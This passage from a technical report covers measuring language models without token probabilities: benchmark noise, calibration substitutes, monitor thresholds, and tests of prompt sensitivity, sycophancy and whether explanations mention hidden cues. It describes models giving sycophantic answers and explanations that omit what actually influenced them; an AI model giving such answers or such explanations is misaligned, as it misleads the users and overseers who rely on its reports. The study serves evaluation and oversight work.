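Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, compared graded and yes-or-no scoring on 30 benchmarks, using open models whose probabilities they could read. Their graded score was bits per byte, the negative log-probability of the reference answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. They defined signal as the gap between the highest and lowest model scores, and noise as how much one model's score varied between the last few saved versions of its training run. They divided both by the average score to make different scales comparable.

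They also tested whether a better ratio led to better decisions. Developers often train a small model on each of several datasets, then train a large model on the dataset that produced the best small one. The last two columns show how often small models, with 150 million parameters, ranked a pair of datasets in the same order as models with a billion.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Correct order, usual score | Correct order, bits per byte |
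|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73% | 73% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 23.8 | 29.0 | 60% | 62% |
| Average score over 30 tasks | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77% | 84% |

On GSM8K, the usual score ranked the datasets no better than chance. The largest gains came on tasks that small models could hardly do. This fits the efficiency formula, because almost every answer on those tasks falls on the same side of the threshold.

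These ratios don't translate directly into the sample sizes above. Heineman and colleagues measured noise between stages of training, while the formulas describe noise from choosing questions and drawing answers. Bits per byte also differs from accuracy, because a model can solve a mathematics problem in words that differ from the reference answer. Using graded scores to predict a larger model's results from smaller ones reduced the error on 73% of benchmarks, but on SQuAD it raised the error from 8% to 28%.

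*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the noise in sampled answers from current commercial models. The researchers, all at Google, wrote 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture, and grouped them into families of four close variants. They collected six answers to each prompt from 18 models at the providers' default settings. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their chance of getting all four variants in a family right four times each averaged 85.8%.

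The stricter measure falls quickly because one wrong answer is enough to fail. For one prompt, Kelly and colleagues calculated the chance that four answers picked from the six would all be correct. That chance is 1/3 if one of the six is wrong and 1/15 if two are. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on whole families, although refusals accounted for 4.4 points of its family result. The gap grew by a factor of 4.5 while the combined margin of error roughly tripled, so the stricter measure separated these two models more clearly.

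An evaluator who collects one answer per question cannot measure this kind of consistency, no matter how many questions there are. A score of 0.70 could come from a model that has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, or from one that always gets the same 70% of questions right and the rest wrong. The average chance of four correct answers in a row to the same question is 0.24 for the first model and 0.70 for the second. Repeated greedy answers would not reveal the difference either, because they produce roughly the same text each time. If the evaluator knew the exact probability p of a correct answer to each question, they could calculate the chance of four correct independent answers directly as p⁴.

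Kelly and colleagues' results also give a rough idea of how much exact probabilities would help on a real test. The chance that four answers to a prompt include both right and wrong ones is 4p(1−p) − 2p²(1−p)². The average of p(1−p), which is the variance due to sampling noise, is therefore between a quarter and two sevenths of the share of mixed sets. That share is the chance of at least one correct answer in four minus the chance that all four are correct. For GPT-6 Luna, one of the weakest models, these chances are 85.4% and 60.9%, so sampling noise is about a third of the variance of a single-answer score. For GPT-6.2 Astra it is only about 5%, compared with 91% in the Beta(7,3) example.

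The Beta(7,3) example overstates the loss for models that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong on each question. On a test like *Humanity's First Exam*, exact probabilities would hardly improve the precision of GPT-6.2 Astra's overall score, and adding questions would help much more. The same may not be true of contested judgments, such as who should get a loan, where a model has less reason to be certain. Evaluators can check which case applies by asking a small set of questions several times before deciding how to allocate the rest of their calls.

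### Probability queries in theory

The loss can be far greater when a model writes free text than in the two-answer examples so far, because the number of possible answers is enormous. In *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data*, Canonne and Rubinfeld (2014) compared an investigator who can only draw samples from an unknown distribution with one who can also ask for the probability of any outcome. They studied the problem in general, without reference to language models.

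The table gives the number of samples or queries needed to succeed at least two thirds of the time, leaving out constant factors. N is the number of possible outcomes. Distance means total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities.

| Task | Samples alone | Samples and probability queries |
|---|---|---|
| Tell a uniform distribution from one at least ε away | √N/ε² | 1/ε |
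| Estimate the distance between two unknown distributions to within γ | N/log N, for a fixed γ | 1/γ² |
| Estimate entropy to within Δ | N/log N, for a fixed Δ | At most log²(N/Δ)/Δ² |
| Count the outcomes that can occur to within εN, if each has probability at least 1/N | N/log N, for a fixed ε | 1/ε² |

The second row matters most for safety, because the distance between the answers to an original and a changed prompt directly measures the model's sensitivity to the change. To estimate it with probability queries, the investigator repeatedly draws an answer to the original prompt and looks up its probability under both prompts. If the changed prompt makes the answer less likely, the investigator records one minus the ratio of the new probability to the old, and otherwise records zero. The average of these numbers estimates the distance. Because each number lies between 0 and 1, the number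 of samples needed depends only on the accuracy wanted, not on N.

We can check the method on the earlier example, in which the probability of "yes" fell from 0.92 to 0.55. A "yes" comes up 92% of the time and contributes 1 − 0.55/0.92, or 0.40. A "no" contributes nothing because it became more likely. The average is 0.92 × 0.40, or 0.37, which equals the fall in probability.

An evaluator who sees only samples has to estimate the probabilities by counting repeats, and when the set of possible answers is huge, most samples never repeat. With only two possible answers, repeats are plentiful. The sampling figures also describe the hardest distributions, so testing a model that puts nearly all its probability on a few phrasings would take far fewer samples. Grouping replies by meaning also reduces N, although the evaluator then ignores changes in wording.

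Canonne and Rubinfeld proved that even with probability queries, estimating distance from uniform to within γ takes at least about 1/γ² samples and queries, so halving the error still takes about four times as many. Their methods for estimating distance and entropy tolerate small proportional errors in the reported probabilities, so an interface that rounded its log-probabilities slightly would still be useful.

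The two estimates also require different access to a language model. Estimating entropy, which measures how spread out the answers are, requires only the probabilities of answers already drawn. An interface that returns log-probabilities for generated tokens is enough, provided the model does not reason first. Measuring the distance between two prompts requires string scoring, because the evaluator has to take an answer generated from one prompt and find its probability under the other.

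## Measuring confidence and calibration without token probabilities

Sampling more answers can make an average more precise, but some safeguards need a confidence figure for each answer. A system may decline to answer when its confidence is low, or pass the question to a person. A monitor, a model that checks another model's actions for danger, may raise an alarm when the probability it assigns to "dangerous" crosses a threshold. These safeguards work only if low-confidence answers are more likely to be wrong. Evaluators who can't see the probabilities have four substitutes: the confidence a model states, agreement among repeated answers, follow-up questions, and a test that adjusts the score of a chosen token.

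### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of its answers with confidence 0.80 are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts n answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

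The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) prefer the Brier score because ECE depends on the choice of bins, and because a model gets its best expected Brier score only by reporting its actual confidence.

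AUROC is the standard measure of a separate property, whether confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The three invented models below are each right on 80 of 100 questions.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
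|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 on every answer | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 on every answer | 0.19 | 0.196 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 on 80 answers (76 right), 0.20 on 20 answers (4 right) | 0 | 0.070 | 0.875 |

Someone who trusted the model that always reports 0.99 would expect one error and get 20. The model that always reports 0.80 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. If a person handled the 20 questions on which the two-level model reported low confidence, the model's error rate on the remaining questions would be 5%, compared with 20% on the full set.

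### Confidence stated in words or numbers

The easiest substitute is to ask the model for a percentage along with its answer. ffrench-Constant and colleagues did this with 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

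Five of the models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among the four options and stating 25% confidence every time. The five aren't necessarily all miscalibrated, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. But no calibrated model should score much above 0.25, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score of 0.367 shows serious miscalibration.

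Stated confidence figures also cluster on a few round numbers. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that the open-weight model Qwen3-32B used only eight different values across a dataset of positive and negative reviews, and more than half of its stated figures were exactly 95%. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of its predictions left an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. To get above 98%, a user had to reject 39.7%, because no threshold lay in between.

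*Enabling Fine-Grained Operating Points for Black-Box LLMs* (Beyazit, Navaneet and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in three models across 11 datasets. Each model stated between 16 and 23 different values, mostly ending in 0 or 5, while the token probabilities of the one open-weight model took 41,671 different values. In a separate test, that model stated 179 different values instead of 28 when given more detailed instructions, but its AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.66, so the figures were less informative despite looking more precise.

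Stated confidence also has a validity problem, because it does not estimate the output probability. A model might give a wrong answer 99% of the time and correctly state that it is only 30% sure of being right. That would be a good forecast for a system that passes doubtful questions to people, but it would mislead an evaluator who wants to know how close the model came to answering differently. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites evidence that stated confidence and output probability are separate inside the network, including a study in which internal states explained differences in stated confidence that token log-probabilities did not.

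Stated confidence also doesn't reliably predict whether an answer is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that small models (three to nine billion parameters) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, says that larger models are often overconfident too, and that reinforcement learning can make their calibration worse.

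Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models by inserting an answer and having the model write only its confidence. On average, the models gave correct answers only 0.056 more confidence than plausible wrong ones. They gave the wrong answer more confidence in 22% of pairs and gave both answers equal confidence in 46%. Changing the wording of a correct answer had a larger effect. The models gave the standard form of a name 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form.

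### Agreement among repeated answers

An evaluator can instead ask the same question K times and use the share of matching replies as the confidence. The share of "yes" replies can take only K+1 values, so four draws give 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A monitor with a threshold of 0.9 would behave like one with a threshold of 0.8, since both require all four replies to agree.

Having so few values can distort comparisons between methods. Merdjanovska and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of predictions rejected, and measured the area under the curve. When they joined the points with straight lines, agreement among four samples scored best of five methods for Qwen3-32B, at 0.808. When they used steps, which count only the thresholds a method really has, agreement came last, at 0.683. Token probabilities scored 0.723 both ways. By convention, accuracy is perfect when every prediction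 is rejected, so a straight line rises towards perfect accuracy after the last real threshold, which probably explains much of the inflated score.

Sampling noise also biases the Brier score upwards. Suppose a model gives a certain answer with probability p, and the evaluator estimates p by the share p̂ of K independent draws. The estimate is right on average, but its variance adds to the squared error:

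$$E\big[(\hat p - y)^2\big] = (p-y)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{K}$$

With four draws per question, the calibrated model that always has confidence 0.80 gets an expected score of 0.200 instead of 0.160. The overconfident model at 0.99 gets 0.199 instead of 0.196, so it looks slightly better than the calibrated one. Adding more questions would make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking. Subtracting p̂(1−p̂)/(K−1) on each question removes the bias, as long as K is at least 2 and the evaluator fixes which answer to score before drawing the samples.

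Expected calibration error (ECE) has a similar bias. With ten draws per question, the calibrated model's shares would mostly scatter between 0.5 and 1, but its accuracy would be 80% at every share. The evaluator would therefore report an ECE of about 0.10, although the model's true ECE is zero.

### Follow-up questions

Evaluators can also question a model about an answer it has just given. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) asked about 50 yes-or-no questions after each answer, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" They recorded the probability of "yes" for each question and trained a linear model on these numbers to predict whether the original answer was right. The replies don't have to be true, because the predictor learns which replies go with errors.

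On school mathematics problems, the method predicted GPT-4o-mini's errors with an AUROC of 0.73. The best alternative, semantic entropy, reached 0.55; it groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are. On GPT-3.5 the lead was much smaller, 0.77 against 0.75. When Sam and colleagues replaced the probabilities with samples in a test on GPT-3.5, the AUROC fell by less than 0.02. The method therefore works without log-probabilities, but asking 50 questions with ten samples each would take 500 calls for every answer.

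Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, changed the original prompt instead of adding questions. They paraphrased it, shuffled or repeated sentences and removed common words, then used the variation in the replies to predict errors. In their example, different changes to a passage that places Normandy in France produced the answers Iceland, Denmark, France and Norway. A predictor trained on one language model also worked on others for the same dataset, which is convenient but suggests that it partly measures how hard a question is, not only how confident a particular model is.

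Both methods need a set of answers that someone has already marked right or wrong. The figure they produce also describes the model and predictor together, so a good predictor can give well-calibrated warnings about a badly calibrated model. Those warnings are useful for deployment, but they don't measure the model's own calibration.

### Threshold tests with a token bias

Some interfaces let customers add a number to a chosen token's logit before decoding, a setting OpenAI calls `logit_bias`. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* shows how to use this setting to test calibration. The study checked its biased queries against the hidden scores of four open-weight models.

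Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and the evaluator wants to know whether the model's probability of "yes" is at least 0.9. The log-odds of 0.9 are 2.20, so the evaluator subtracts 2.20 from the logit of "yes" and requests a greedy answer. If the model still answers "yes", its original probability was at least 0.9. Repeating the query with other thresholds narrows down the probability, but the paper shows that one query per question is enough to estimate an average.

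To estimate the Brier score, the evaluator picks a random threshold t between 0 and 1 for each question. If the right answer is "yes" and the model's probability is below t, the evaluator records 2(1−t). If the right answer is "no" and the probability is at least t, the evaluator records 2t. Otherwise the evaluator records zero. The average of these values over all possible thresholds is exactly the Brier score, so the estimate is unbiased. The random thresholds add a variance of at most 1/3 per question. For the invented model that always has confidence 0.80, this roughly doubles the variance, so the evaluator needs about twice as many questions as with exact probabilities for the same precision.

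Expected calibration error (ECE) is harder to estimate without token probabilities. In theory, and in simulations with a calibrated model, the estimate's squared error shrinks with the number of questions N as N^(−2/5), compared with N^(−2/3) when exact probabilities are available. Halving the typical error therefore takes about 32 times as many questions instead of eight times as many.

The experimenters compared the substitutes on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after splitting each multiple-choice question into true-or-false questions. The table gives each method's typical error in estimating the ECE. "Threshold search" means repeated threshold queries on the same question.

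| Model | ECE from probabilities | One threshold query | Stated confidence | One sample | Eight samples | Threshold search, four queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.131 | 0.001 | 0.110 | 0.164 | 0.021 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.060 | 0.012 | 0.404 | 0.371 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.145 | 0.001 | 0.298 | 0.274 | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.194 | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.050 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

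Llama's calibration error was fairly small, at 0.060, but estimating it from stated confidence would have given a figure of more than 0.4. On Qwen, stated confidence did slightly better than a threshold query. Qwen's probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, so even crude estimates came near them.

The probability that the test recovers also depends on how the answers are labeled. Swapping which of the letters A and B stood for "true" changed the probability of the same answer by an average of 23 percentage points in Mistral and 20 in Llama. The experimenters assigned the letters at random so that the models' bias toward one letter would average out.

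Few evaluators of current flagship models can use the test, because it requires greedy decoding as well as a token bias. GPT-6.1 Terra accepts a temperature setting only in the mode that also returns log-probabilities, so an evaluator who can set the temperature can read the log-probabilities directly. The test is most useful on interfaces that hide log-probabilities but still allow users to set both the temperature and a token bias.

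### How the substitutes compare with token probabilities

Stated confidence sometimes does better than token probabilities. On four classification datasets, Merdjanovska and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.661 and an ECE of 0.235, compared with 0.623 and 0.283 for its token probabilities. Random numbers, included as a check, had an ECE of 0.223, lower than either method's. Since random numbers can't rank answers, a low ECE is weak evidence that a confidence measure is useful.

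A consistency measure also did well in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026). For GPT-4o on scientific claims, the ECE was 0.371 for stated confidence, 0.368 for a measure based on token probabilities, and 0.300 for consistency. Consistency also had the lowest ECE on two other datasets. The researchers measured consistency by comparing judgments made under different assumptions, so the result may not hold when it is measured by repeating the same question.

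In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) found that stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers less well than token probabilities did. Across seven open-weight models answering multiple-choice questions in English, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.82 and stated confidence had 0.71. On the same questions in 16 African languages, the figures were 0.60 and 0.54.

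Some of this disagreement may come from which prompt researchers used when measuring token probabilities. Kim and Kang kept each answer and its stated confidence the same, and changed only the text before the answer. Token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568 after a bare question, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. They reached 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The better measure switched in eight of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, counting only switches that the confidence intervals supported. The prompt that produced the answer is the relevant one for a system that decides whether to give its own answer.

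The final token of a reasoning model is often nearly certain, so how the substitutes compare with each other matters more for these models. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on 17 tasks. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Subject | Stated confidence, one sample | Stated confidence, eight samples | Agreement, eight samples | Both combined, two samples |
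|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Sciences and economics | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities, law and business | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

The combined measure is the average of agreement and stated confidence. With two samples, it did better than either signal alone with eight, a large saving because samples from a reasoning model are expensive. An evaluator who can make only a few calls per question should therefore ask for a stated confidence each time and use both signals.

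### Ranking answers and guaranteeing an error rate

Even without probabilities, an evaluator can support the claim that a model's less confident answers are less reliable. Most of the substitutes above rank answers by likely correctness better than chance, and the evaluator can check this on any set of answers marked right or wrong. If the ranking does beat chance, giving a person the least confident answers to review will catch more errors than giving them the same number chosen at random.

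It is much harder to guarantee an error rate at a set threshold, such as "answers above 95% confidence are wrong less than 1% of the time". When stated confidence values cluster, there may be no threshold that gives an error rate near the target. Beyazit and colleagues calculated how finely a user could adjust precision, the share of positive decisions that are correct. The smallest adjustment always available was between 8 and 13 percentage points with stated confidence and about 0.1 points with token probabilities.

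A confidence threshold set under one condition can also fail under another. Kim and Kang found that the average token probability of the same answers was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 in the prompt that produced them, so a threshold chosen for one prompt would not work for the other. Grimbly measured what share of African-language questions a model could answer, starting with its most confident answers, without exceeding its English error rate. Ranking by token probability gave a share of 7.6%, while a perfect ranking of the same answers would have given 50.8%. Ranking by agreement among samples gave a share of zero in the three models tested, with either 10 or 40 samples.

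Recalibration, which adjusts confidence figures to match observed accuracy, reduced the ECE on the African-language questions from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the share that a model could safely answer stayed at 7.5%. Recalibration changes the figures but not their order, so the same wrong answers stay near the top. A developer could therefore report a low calibration error for a system that still can't identify a useful number of safe answers.

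Monitors may need especially fine thresholds. When three open models judged mathematical reasoning in *Auditing the Judge* (2026), between 68% and 96% of their probabilities of "yes" were within 0.02 of 0 or 1. Any threshold between 0.02 and 0.98 would divide these cases the same way. With log-probabilities, an evaluator could set the threshold at 0.999. An interface that returned only the top 20 tokens would be enough, since that limit changed the AUROC by less than 0.0001. Ten samples could not support such a fine threshold, because a judge with a probability of 0.99 would give ten identical replies 90% of the time, and one with 0.999 would do so 99% of the time.

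To guarantee an error rate above a confidence threshold, the evaluator has to mark answers that were not used to choose the threshold. This is true even with exact token probabilities, because a model can be confidently wrong. If 300 randomly chosen answers above the threshold contain no errors, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the error rate there is below about 1%. The method works with any confidence measure, but the result applies only to that model, prompt and kind of question. If the provider replaces the model, the evaluator has to mark another 300 answers.

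## Measuring how far an answer moves when the input changes

Many safety tests compare a model's answers to two prompts that differ in one detail, rather than measuring its confidence in a single answer. A discrimination audit changes an applicant's age or race. A test for sycophancy, or deference to the user, adds the user's opinion to see whether the answer moves towards it. A hidden-cue audit adds a hint or an irrelevant word, then checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. A wording test rephrases the question without changing its meaning. All four tests measure sensitivity to the change, but they need different measures of it, and some of these lose much less than others when probabilities are unavailable.

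### Probability, log-odds, distance and flips

Let p be the probability of "yes" for the original prompt and q the probability for the changed one. The simplest measure of sensitivity is the change in probability, q − p. Another is the change in log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The two can disagree about which shifts are large.

| Probability of "yes" | Change in probability | Change in log-odds | Greedy answer |
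|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 to 0.56 | +0.05 | +0.20 | Same |
| 0.94 to 0.99 | +0.05 | +1.84 | Same |
| 0.48 to 0.52 | +0.04 | +0.16 | Flips |
| 0.92 to 0.55 | −0.37 | −2.24 | Same |

If "yes" means approving a loan, the shift in the second row cuts refusals from 6% to 1%. On the probability scale, this shift is the same size as the one in the first row, which cuts refusals only from 49% to 44%.

When a question has more than two possible answers, evaluators can use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the answers' probabilities before and after the input changes. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 72B had to decide whether a description of a street scene implied that an older man was outdoors. The model gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%.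 After the experimenters changed "the building" to "the greyish building", it gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8%, and the distance was 0.94. The model's explanation did not mention "greyish".

With two possible answers, the distance is the absolute value of q − p. A discrimination audit needs the sign of q − p, because it has to show which group the model favours. A wording test usually needs the distance, because signed changes can cancel out. If a rephrasing raises the probability of "yes" on half the questions and lowers it by the same amount on the other half, the average signed change is zero even though every probability changed.

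An evaluator who sees only decoded answers usually reports the flip rate, the share of questions on which the two answers differ. A two-way answer flips under greedy decoding only if p and q lie on opposite sides of 0.5, but under sampling it can flip even if p and q are equal.

### Discrimination measured in log-odds

Tamkin and colleagues used log-odds in their 2023 discrimination test because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. If a model already approves the comparison group with probability 0.95, another group's probability can be at most 0.05 higher, however strongly the model favours it. For each prompt, they divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", then converted the result to log-odds. They used a regression to estimate how each group's log-odds differed from those of a 60-year-old white man, allowing the effect to vary between decisions.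 Averaging the differences directly gave very similar figures.

They also rewrote the questions in several styles, including an emotional plea and a formal bulleted list. The bias stayed in the same direction, but the emotional version generally made it larger and the formal list made it smaller. An audit that used only one style would therefore have found the right direction, but the size it measured would have depended partly on which style it used.

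Some added instructions, such as a statement that discrimination was illegal, reduced the average score to about 0.15. The resulting decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the originals. A shift of 0.15 moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.54. In a greedy test, a shift of that size in an applicant's favour would flip only the answers whose probabilities started between 0.46 and 0.50, so an evaluator could easily mistake the reduced bias for no bias.

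These results describe Claude 2.0. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement on Claude Fable 5.2, which always reasons before answering, so they have to sample decisions and compare the share of "yes" answers for each group.

Sampling works well for measuring the average change in probability, because the difference between two "yes" rates is an unbiased estimate of it, even with only one answer per prompt. This fits Goyal and colleagues' finding that extra queries mattered more than deeper access for estimating a gap between groups. Log-odds are harder to estimate. If "yes" has a probability of 0.95, ten sampled answers will all be "yes" 60% of the time, which makes the estimated log-odds infinite. The evaluator can avoid this by fitting one logistic regression to all the yes-or-no answers instead of calculating log-odds for each question.

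### Why agreement between random answers is not a distance

Evaluators often treat a high rate of matching answers as evidence that a change had little effect. With sampled answers, that can be wrong. If an evaluator draws one answer to each prompt, both are "yes" with probability pq and both are "no" with probability (1−p)(1−q). The chance that they match, which we can call the cross-agreement, is

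$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)$$

Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.7 for both prompts, so changing the prompt had no effect. The cross-agreement is 0.49 + 0.09, or 0.58. If the second prompt instead raises the probability to 0.8, the cross-agreement rises to 0.56 + 0.06, or 0.62. The model looks more stable even though its answer probabilities have shifted, because the second prompt makes the more likely answer even more likely.

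The problem is worse when p is exactly 0.5, because the cross-agreement is then 0.5 no matter how likely the changed prompt makes "yes". Adding more questions of this kind would never reveal the effect.

The remedy is to measure self-agreement as well, by drawing two answers to the same prompt and checking whether they match. Self-agreement is p² + (1−p)² for the original prompt and q² + (1−q)² for the changed one. Adding these two and subtracting twice the cross-agreement gives

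$$\big[p^2+(1-p)^2\big]+\big[q^2+(1-q)^2\big]-2\big[pq+(1-p)(1-q)\big]=2(p-q)^2$$

The "yes" terms, p² + q² − 2pq, equal (p−q)². The "no" terms equal ((1−p)−(1−q))², which is also (p−q)². The result is zero only if p and q are equal. The table starts from a probability of 0.7, where the original self-agreement is 0.58.

| New probability of "yes" | Cross-agreement | New self-agreement | Corrected result, 2(p−q)² |
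|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

The correction also recovers the fall in probability in the first worked example, where "yes" went from 0.92 to 0.55 and two sampled answers matched 54% of the time. The self-agreements are 0.853 and 0.505, and the cross-agreement is 0.542. Adding the self-agreements and subtracting twice the cross-agreement gives 0.274. Halving that and taking the square root gives 0.37, the true fall.

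To measure how far an answer moves, the evaluator has to repeat both the original prompt and the changed one. Suppose the change raises the probability of "yes" from p = 0.7 to q = 0.8. Two answers to the original prompt differ 42% of the time, while an answer to the original and an answer to the changed prompt differ 38% of the time, so repeating only the original would hide the change. Two answers to the changed prompt differ 32% of the time, which brings the average of the two repeat rates to 37%. The one-point difference between 38% and 37% equals (p−q)².

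### How many extra draws the correction needs

The evaluator needs at least two independent answers to each prompt, which means four calls per question instead of two. The evaluator pairs the first answer to the original prompt with the first answer to the changed prompt, and the second with the second. The question scores 2 if both pairs flip in the same direction, −2 if they flip in opposite directions, and 0 otherwise. If the change had no effect, random flips are equally likely in either direction, so the scores average zero. The evaluator keeps the negative scores because setting them to zero would create an apparent effect even when the change had none.

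Comparing every answer to one prompt with every answer to the other uses the same calls more efficiently. Suppose half the questions move from 0.7 to 0.8 and the other half from 0.8 to 0.7. To detect the shift with 80% power, an evaluator would need roughly the following, based on the formula from the comparison of two prompts.

| Answers to each prompt | Questions | Total calls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,700 | 35,000 |
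| 10 | 340 | 6,900 |
| 20 | 110 | 4,500 |

Repeating questions makes this measurement more accurate, although the advice for estimating an average score is not to repeat them. With few answers per question, most of the error comes from multiplying one noisy estimate by another, and that part shrinks in proportion to the square of the number of answers per question. The figures assume that the answers to every question shift by the same amount, so a real test would also need enough questions to cover shifts of different sizes.

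If the probability of "yes" rose from 0.7 to 0.8 on every question, comparing the two "yes" rates would need only about 290 questions and 580 calls. An evaluator who expects a change in a particular direction, such as a model favouring younger applicants, should therefore test the difference in rates first. The corrected distance is for changes whose direction varies between questions.

The same correction works with more than two answers. It gives the sum of (P(x) − Q(x))² over all answers, where P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of answer x before and after the change. This sum can be very small when there are many possible answers. If a model chooses evenly among 100 replies before the change and among 100 completely different replies afterwards, the total variation distance is 1, but the sum is only 0.02, the same as when the probability of one of two possible answers moves from 0.7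 to 0.8. Grouping replies by meaning before counting matches prevents much of this reduction.

An evaluator can use the correction without knowing the temperature, as long as it stays the same for every call. The result describes the answers the service gives under its own settings. It gives the shift in the model's raw probabilities only if those settings leave the probabilities unchanged.

### Explanations that mention the wrong things

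Tests of models' explanations show how much a flip count can matter, though not quite for the reason researchers first gave. In 2023, Atanasova and colleagues introduced a test that inserts a random adjective or adverb into a question. If the model's answer flips and its explanation does not mention the new word, the test counts the explanation as unfaithful.

Siegel, Heess and two colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the test misses large probability shifts that don't flip the answer, and that it gives a perfect score to an explanation that repeats the whole question, since that always includes the inserted word. They replaced the score with the correlation between the total variation distance each insertion caused and whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word. A useful explanation should mention influential words more often than words that have little effect.

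The new score changed the ranking of the datasets. These are the results for Llama 2 70B when it answered first and explained afterwards.

| Task | Unfaithful explanations, flip test | Correlation with probability shift |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice common sense | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Which of two sentences violates common sense | 70.0% | 0.172 |

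The multiple-choice explanations looked best on the flip test and worst on the new one. They were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned influential words about as often as words that made no difference.

The 2024 test both replaced flips with probabilities and penalized explanations that mention everything. The 2025 follow-up by Siegel and colleagues separated these changes by calculating the same correlation with flips alone. Across datasets, models and prompts, the flip-only correlation explained 92% of the variation in the probability-based score, compared with 9% for the original flip test. Most of the difference in verdicts therefore came from penalizing indiscriminate mentions, and the probabilities mattered less than the 2024 paper's title, *The Probabilities Also Matter*, suggests. Siegel and colleagues recommend the flip-only version as a replacement but still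 consider probabilities useful for examining individual examples.

This is good evidence that flips can be enough for comparing models, under conditions that an outside evaluator may not have. Siegel and colleagues used 20,000 insertions per dataset. On the task of spotting the nonsensical sentence, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen 2.5 72B's answer. That is about 280 flips in 20,000 insertions, but an evaluator limited to 500 insertions would see only about seven.

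They also set the temperature to zero, which the flagship interfaces no longer allow. Suppose 1.4% of insertions change the most probable answer, but two sampled answers to the same prompt differ 5% of the time. Sampling noise would then cause about four in five of the recorded changes, and the correlation would shrink towards zero.

The correlation has another weakness, with or without probabilities. If explanations mention 80% of the words that flip an answer and 20% of the words that don't, their flip-only correlation is 0.60 when half of all insertions cause flips, but only 0.17 when 1.4% do. Two equally informative sets of explanations can get very different scores because the inserted words had different effects.

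Siegel and colleagues' second new measure avoids this by keeping the two mention rates separate. They asked each model for explanations of five lengths, plotted one rate against the other, and measured the area under the curve. This measure needs only text, so they could also apply it to seven closed models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Larger models scored higher within each family. But the tasks were common-sense questions, which give a model little incentive to hide anything, so the trend may not extend to explanations of behaviour that people would disapprove of.

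### Probability shifts and changed choices side by side

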